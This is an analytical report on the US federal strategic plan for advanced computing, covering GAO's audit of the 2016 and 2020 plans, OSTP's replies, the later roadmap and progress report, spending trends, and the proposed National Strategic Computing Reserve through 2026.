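The subcommittee's main example of partnership was the COVID-19 HPC Consortium, which the White House, DOE, NSF and IBM launched on 22 March 2020. NASA, universities and other companies also took part. The members gave researchers around the world free access to powerful computers for pandemic research in fields such as epidemiology and virology.

The National Science and Technology Council credited the consortium with "breakthrough scientific research", but gave no particular discovery as an example.

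The consortium is also weak evidence of what a standing subcommittee can achieve, because it began eight months before the plan came out and had direct White House backing.

### How GAO carried out its audit

GAO conducted its audit from August 2020 to September 2021 at the request of Senator Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee. It examined what agencies had done to carry out the 2016 plan and whether the 2020 plan had the features of a good national strategy.

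For the 2016 plan, the auditors sent the ten agencies questionnaires about their activities, spending and difficulties from July 2015 to March 2021. They checked the answers on funding against budget documents and interviewed officials. They also interviewed ten people outside government: six academics, three representatives of companies that make chips or HPC systems, and one from an electrical engineering trade association. All ten had attended planning meetings for the 2019 Update or the 2020 plan. GAO warned that their views might not represent those of other participants. They may also have been better informed than most outsiders, which would give more weight to their complaint about missing progress reports.

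The auditors assessed the 2020 plan against six "desirable characteristics" that GAO first set out in 2004 for strategies against terrorism. Each characteristic has several elements, such as a cost estimate or a way to monitor progress. The auditors rated a characteristic as fully addressed if the plan had all its elements, substantially addressed if it had more than half, partially addressed if it had half or fewer, and not addressed if it had none. Two analysts rated the plan separately, and a third assessed any element they disagreed on.

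### Work on the 2016 plan

The agencies reported taking steps on all 71 efforts in the 2016 plan. They described 69 as ongoing, while DOE called one of its efforts mostly complete and another partially complete. This is weak evidence of success, because the agencies were reporting on themselves and most of the work belonged to programmes that already existed. Many of the efforts also appear to have had no defined end, since nearly all were still "ongoing" after five years.

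NOAA moved more than 130 datasets, including historical weather observations, to commercial cloud systems where the public could use them. The Department of Defense created software for teaching aerodynamic design and analysis, and more than 120 companies and 20 academic institutions had used it by 2021. By fiscal year 2020, NSF had made 75 awards under a new programme to train people for careers in cyberinfrastructure.

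The most common complaint was lack of funding, which six of the ten agencies called their greatest challenge. The plan had received little new money outside DOE's exascale programme. NIST's research on alternative materials for chips slowed when expected funding did not arrive. DOE officials said that other agencies could not afford to adapt the results of the exascale project to their own missions. NOAA reported investing about $3.8 million over five years, less than 0.2% of what DOE obligated for exascale computing.

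Agencies also had trouble finding staff. NASA struggled to recruit people who knew both quantum computing and earth science, and NIST was competing with universities and companies for specialists. More coordination could help agencies share these specialists but would not increase the total number available.

### Ratings of the 2020 plan

The 2020 plan did well on two of the six characteristics.

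| Characteristic | GAO's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Fully addressed | Describes three groups of agencies and how they work together |
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Substantially addressed | Explains its aims and origins, but makes no comparison with the national AI and quantum initiatives |
| Goals, activities and performance measures | Partially addressed | Has goals and activities, but no performance measures or process for monitoring progress |
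| Problem definition and risk assessment | Partially addressed | Describes the challenges, but does not assess threats such as cyberattacks |
| Resources, investments and risk management | Not addressed | Has no cost estimates or funding needs |
| Integration and implementation | Not addressed | Does not assign activities to agencies or explain how related initiatives would share resources |

The auditors' top rating for roles looks generous. They gave it because the plan describes what each group of agencies should do, but under the last characteristic they criticised the plan for not assigning specific activities to individual agencies.

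The plan does include steps to protect supply chains and information, but it does not assess which threats are most likely or would do the most damage. Without that assessment, it is hard to decide which protections to fund first.

The missing assignments also make the 2020 plan harder to audit. The 2016 plan assigned 71 efforts to named agencies, so GAO could send out a questionnaire asking about each one, but it couldn't do the same for the 2020 plan.

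### GAO's recommendations and the replies

GAO made two recommendations to the director of OSTP and marked both as priorities:

1. Address each of the six characteristics, "as practicable", in the coming roadmap for the 2020 plan or in some other way.
2. Publish annual reports on progress in carrying out the plan, in consultation with the ten agencies.

OSTP agreed with both and promised an annual report, but made an exception for characteristics it thought unreasonable to expect in a federal strategy. It said strategies do not include costs because the government writes them before it draws up budgets and Congress appropriates money. Agencies do not usually commit to milestones until they have a budget, and the yearly budget process makes longer commitments difficult. OSTP therefore thought such details belonged in an implementation plan, once agencies knew their funding. OSTP and many agency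 officials had also told the auditors that research costs are hard to predict.

DOE officials who helped draft the plan gave a different reason for its lack of detail, saying they had deliberately kept the discussion of implementation broad to win the agencies' initial support. Their caution is understandable, because the subcommittee could not give orders and an agency that objected to its assignment might have withdrawn its support. But the 2016 plan had assigned specific work to the same ten agencies without promising them money, largely by listing tasks they already planned to do.

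OSTP's argument about budgets is sound for costs. A strategy that promised money Congress had not provided would mislead its readers, though a rough cost range could still help Congress decide whether the plan was worth funding. The argument does not explain the lack of monitoring, because an agency can report what it did last year without knowing next year's budget. Yet in July 2021 OSTP officials said they did not expect the roadmap to include performance measures or a monitoring process either.

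GAO acknowledged in its response that agencies have limited freedom to commit to spending and milestones in a strategy. It pointed out that its first recommendation already allowed for this, since OSTP had to act only "as practicable", could use documents other than the roadmap and had no deadline. These terms made the recommendation easy to accept, but they also let OSTP decide which gaps to fill and when.

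## What agencies reported, and where the plan stands in 2026

### The roadmap of May 2022

OSTP first addressed the plan's lack of agency assignments. In May 2022 it issued NITRD's *Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem Strategic Plan FY2022 Implementation Roadmap*, which covers the research and development agencies planned under each objective of the 2020 plan. GAO found that the roadmap assigned specific activities to agencies and described how they would coordinate with related initiatives, such as quantum information science. The 2020 plan had done neither.

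The change was probably smaller for the agencies. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal year 2022 was already seven months old. NITRD's summary also refers to activities that agencies were "currently planning to implement". Like the 2016 plan, the roadmap seems mostly to have collected work that agencies already intended to do.

It still had no performance measures and no process for monitoring progress. In January 2023, OSTP told GAO that a progress report would deal with more of the missing characteristics. GAO's October 2023 update lists the first recommendation as partially addressed and the second, on annual reports, as open.

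### The progress report of June 2024

The progress report, published in June 2024, covers fiscal years 2021 to 2023 together, although GAO had asked for annual reports. The National Science and Technology Council arranged it by the plan's sub-objectives and described it as a selection of highlights. It has many figures for money spent, people trained and computing hours delivered, but no targets to compare them with. It also does not cover the roadmap's assignments one by one, so readers cannot tell which activities agencies finished, delayed or dropped.

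GAO's ratings date from October 2023, too early to show whether this was enough to close either recommendation. Judging by the report's contents, OSTP had started reporting publicly, but it had produced one report in three years instead of one a year, and the performance measures were still missing.

The council wrote that since 2020 agencies had "worked to realize the vision laid out in the strategic plan", which suggests that the plan caused the results. But several of the most prominent programmes began before the plan was published, so it could not have caused theirs.

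### Federating the computers

The plan's first sub-objective was to federate the country's computing resources. The National Science and Technology Council counted a hybrid system of agencies' own machines and commercial clouds as a key achievement. It cited NSF's CloudBank programme and NIH's STRIDES, which makes commercial cloud services cheaper and simpler for biomedical researchers to use.

By 2021, STRIDES had supported more than 1,785 research programmes and given them access to over 253 petabytes of data. These figures are too early to show much about what changed after the plan was published, and NIH had set up the first partnership more than two years before the plan, in July 2018. Access to a commercial cloud is also only part of federation, because it does not by itself let a researcher move work between, for example, a NASA computer and an NSF one.

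DOE's Integrated Research Infrastructure, which began in 2023, is closer to what the plan described. DOE intends it to connect the instruments at 28 scientific facilities with the department's supercomputers and fast network, so that scientists can analyse data almost as soon as they collect it. The plan may have influenced this work, but by 2020 DOE's Superfacility project had already automated data processing for several experiments, including the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. The new infrastructure also connects only DOE facilities.

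All federally supported HPC systems can now run containers, which package a program with the software it needs and make it easier to move between machines. NSF has also awarded $52 million over five years for ACCESS, a programme that helps researchers use computers at many centres.

In 2024, the council still called the national system "loosely federated" and said agencies would have to do more to make it interoperable. It blamed rapidly changing technology and the agencies' different needs. The plan also has no rule for setting priorities between agencies, which probably contributes to the problem.

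### Software, research and training

The largest software result was the Extreme-Scale Scientific Software Stack, from DOE's Exascale Computing Project. It is a collection of about 80 packages that work together on machines from laptops to exascale computers, with a new release every quarter. This is the kind of portable software the plan asked for, but the project grew out of the 2015 exascale effort and was well under way by 2020. The National Science and Technology Council said agencies still had to extend this work to other applications and keep it up to date.

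CITADEL, a set of security protocols that Oak Ridge introduced in 2021, is a more likely example of the plan's influence. It lets researchers use confidential data on the Summit and Frontier supercomputers. Before CITADEL, medical records containing doctors' free-form notes generally stayed off the machines, because software could not remove names and addresses from notes as easily as from structured records. In 2022, researchers used CITADEL to analyse veterans' health records on Summit. CITADEL's timing and purpose fit the plan's request for secure ways to share sensitive data, but the council gives no evidence that the plan prompted the work.

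The biggest item in AI research is a network of 25 National AI Research Institutes, led by NSF. Each receives about $20 million over five years, for a total of about $500 million, and together they connect more than 500 institutions. NSF launched the programme in 2020, and Congress authorised the institutes in a separate law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, so they would almost certainly exist without the plan.

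Some smaller AI projects match the plan more closely. Argonne's AI Testbed, which opened to users in 2022, lets scientists try their programs on new kinds of AI chips. The plan had called for this kind of trial system. In 2022, a team that included Argonne researchers won a special Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, for using language-model techniques to study how the coronavirus evolves.

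On fairness and explainability, the council cited DOE research and a risk management framework from NIST. Both are relevant, but the council reported no measurements of whether AI systems had become fairer or easier to explain. Quantum computing and new materials had attracted substantial investment but were still in basic research.

For the workforce, NSF began the CSGrad4US fellowships in 2021 to help people with bachelor's degrees return to university for a doctorate in computing. It selected 169 people in three rounds, and 68 of them had started their doctorates by the time of the report. The council also listed a DOE fellowship that has supported 565 doctoral students since 1991.

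The closest match to the plan's unusual emphasis on careers is RCD-Nexus, an NSF-funded centre for people who run research computing and data services. It produced a guide to job families that is very similar to the plan's job classifications, and hiring managers around the country were adopting it. But the centre started in May 2021, only six months after the plan came out, so the idea may well be older than the plan.

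The plan also called for agencies to measure which training programmes succeed. The progress report mostly gives participant numbers, with little on how many people stay in the field. The council acknowledged that private companies still competed strongly for the same people and that keeping those people would require more money.

### Spending before and after the progress report

No agency has a budget line for the 2020 plan. The National Science and Technology Council instead used two of the categories in which agencies report their computing research to NITRD:

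- Enabling R&D for High-Capability Computing Systems (EHCS) covers research towards better computers, including new designs, algorithms and system software.
- High-Capability Computing Infrastructure and Applications (HCIA) covers providing and running the computers, together with the networks, storage, services and application software that scientists need to use them.

These categories include work that would have happened without the plan and omit some work that belongs to it, so they show the general trend but not the plan's cost. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026) continues the series.

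| Fiscal year | EHCS ($ million) | HCIA ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, actual | 445.0 | 1,576.0 | 2,021.0 |
| 2022, actual | 575.0 | 1,654.6 | 2,229.6 |
| 2023, enacted | 544.2 | 1,907.0 | 2,451.2 |
| 2024, actual | 548.8 | 1,897.4 | 2,446.2 |
| 2025, estimated | 488.3 | 1,894.1 | 2,382.4 |
| 2026, requested | 282.0 | 1,429.8 | 1,711.8 |

Both categories grew by more than 20 percent between 2021 and 2023, and the council took this as a sign of the agencies' commitment. NIH accounted for more than half of the net increase and DOE's main research offices for most of the rest. NSF's total rose by about 1 percent and the Department of Defense's fell by 9 percent. Both are among the plan's three lead agencies, and one would expect to see the increase in all three if the plan had been driving it. High inflation in those years also reduced what the extra money could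 buy.

Spending then levelled off, and the president's request for 2026 would cut the total by 28 percent from the 2025 estimate. NSF's funding would fall the most, from $361 million to $72 million, while DOE's would fall by only about 3 percent. Congress decides the final spending, but a cut of that size at NSF would affect the parts of the plan meant for researchers outside the government's own laboratories, because NSF supports ACCESS, CloudBank and much of the training.

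### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The FACE subcommittee produced one substantial proposal of its own, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (October 2021), which it issued with the NITRD subcommittee. Seven of the eight writers were FACE co-chairs. The report proposed a permanent successor to the COVID-19 HPC Consortium that could also respond to hurricanes, earthquakes, chemical spills and other emergencies.

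By then the consortium had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects, but the writers acknowledged drawbacks. Staff had taken on much extra work, and other research had to wait while the machines were used for pandemic projects. Because the members had no formal agreement on intellectual property, they could support only open, publishable research, which excluded private companies' confidential work on treatments. The writers also thought the consortium would have achieved more if it had involved NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) earlier.

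Their model was the Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can support the military in wartime. Computer owners would sign agreements before an emergency. Under one option, the government would pay for extra capacity when an agency installed a new system. The agency could normally use that capacity, but in a crisis it would have to hand over a much larger share of the machine. A programme office would manage the reserve and hold at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve the rules for activating it. These arrangements would give agencies an agreed way to set priorities during emergencies.

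The estimated cost was $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million for software to link the computers. The extra capacity would cost 20 percent of an agency's annual investment in computing resources. One fifth of all HCIA spending in fiscal year 2021 would be about $315 million. The actual cost would be lower, because that category covers more than computers and some agencies might not join, but it would still be far higher than the cost of the office.

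The proposal drew on limited outside advice. A public request for ideas received only seven responses, one of them from the consortium's own executive committee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a supercomputer maker, argued that members should not be able to opt out when their resources matched a need. The proposal instead relied on agreements and incentives to volunteer, which are easier to accept but less certain to work in a crisis.

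Progress since then has been slow. The government set up a pilot programme office, and in August 2024 NITRD's coordination office sponsored a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed a natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, without testing any computers. The reserve was "not yet an operational entity", and the participants had not settled whether it should help with emergency operations, research or both. A lack of legal authority would be a major obstacle to agencies taking part, and Cohen and Patel advised establishing that authority before a crisis.

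In March 2025, NITRD, DOE and NSF held a workshop on computer methods for making decisions under uncertainty, partly to provide tools for the reserve. According to the SCI Institute, a computing research centre at the University of Utah, data-sharing agreements were outside the workshop's scope, although the 2021 proposal had called data critical to success. The workshop is the latest activity NITRD lists for the pilot office. NITRD still describes the office's purpose as "to envision a pathway" to rapid computing access. The office's members come from the Army, DOE, NIH, NSF and NITRD, but not from FEMA.

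### The plan and its subcommittee in 2026

In May 2026, NITRD's website still listed the FACE subcommittee under the NSTC's Committee on Technology. The list is undated and may be old, so it does not prove that the subcommittee still meets. The latest firm evidence that it was active is the June 2024 progress report. The NSTC does not appear to have published another progress report since then, or a replacement for the 2020 plan.

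The plan therefore seems to remain formally in place, but it has little visible role in how the government now explains its computing research. The National Science and Technology Council's budget supplement of May 2026 describes both high-capability computing categories without mentioning the plan. For AI, the supplement cites America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025.

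Agencies still work on much of what the plan covered, including quantum and neuromorphic computers, portable software, shared standards and partnerships with industry. The supplement also includes the aim of a "robust HCC ecosystem" (HCC is high-capability computing). The workforce objective has changed more. AI skills now come first, the aim of a more diverse workforce no longer appears, and the 2026 request for education and workforce research is less than half the 2025 estimate.

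DOE's Genesis Mission, a newer programme that applies AI and supercomputers to scientific research, overlaps with several of the plan's aims. It is unclear whether the programme draws on the plan or has taken over any of the subcommittee's work. DOE could connect its own laboratories without the subcommittee, but sharing computers with NSF, NASA or NIH would require a body to coordinate the agencies.
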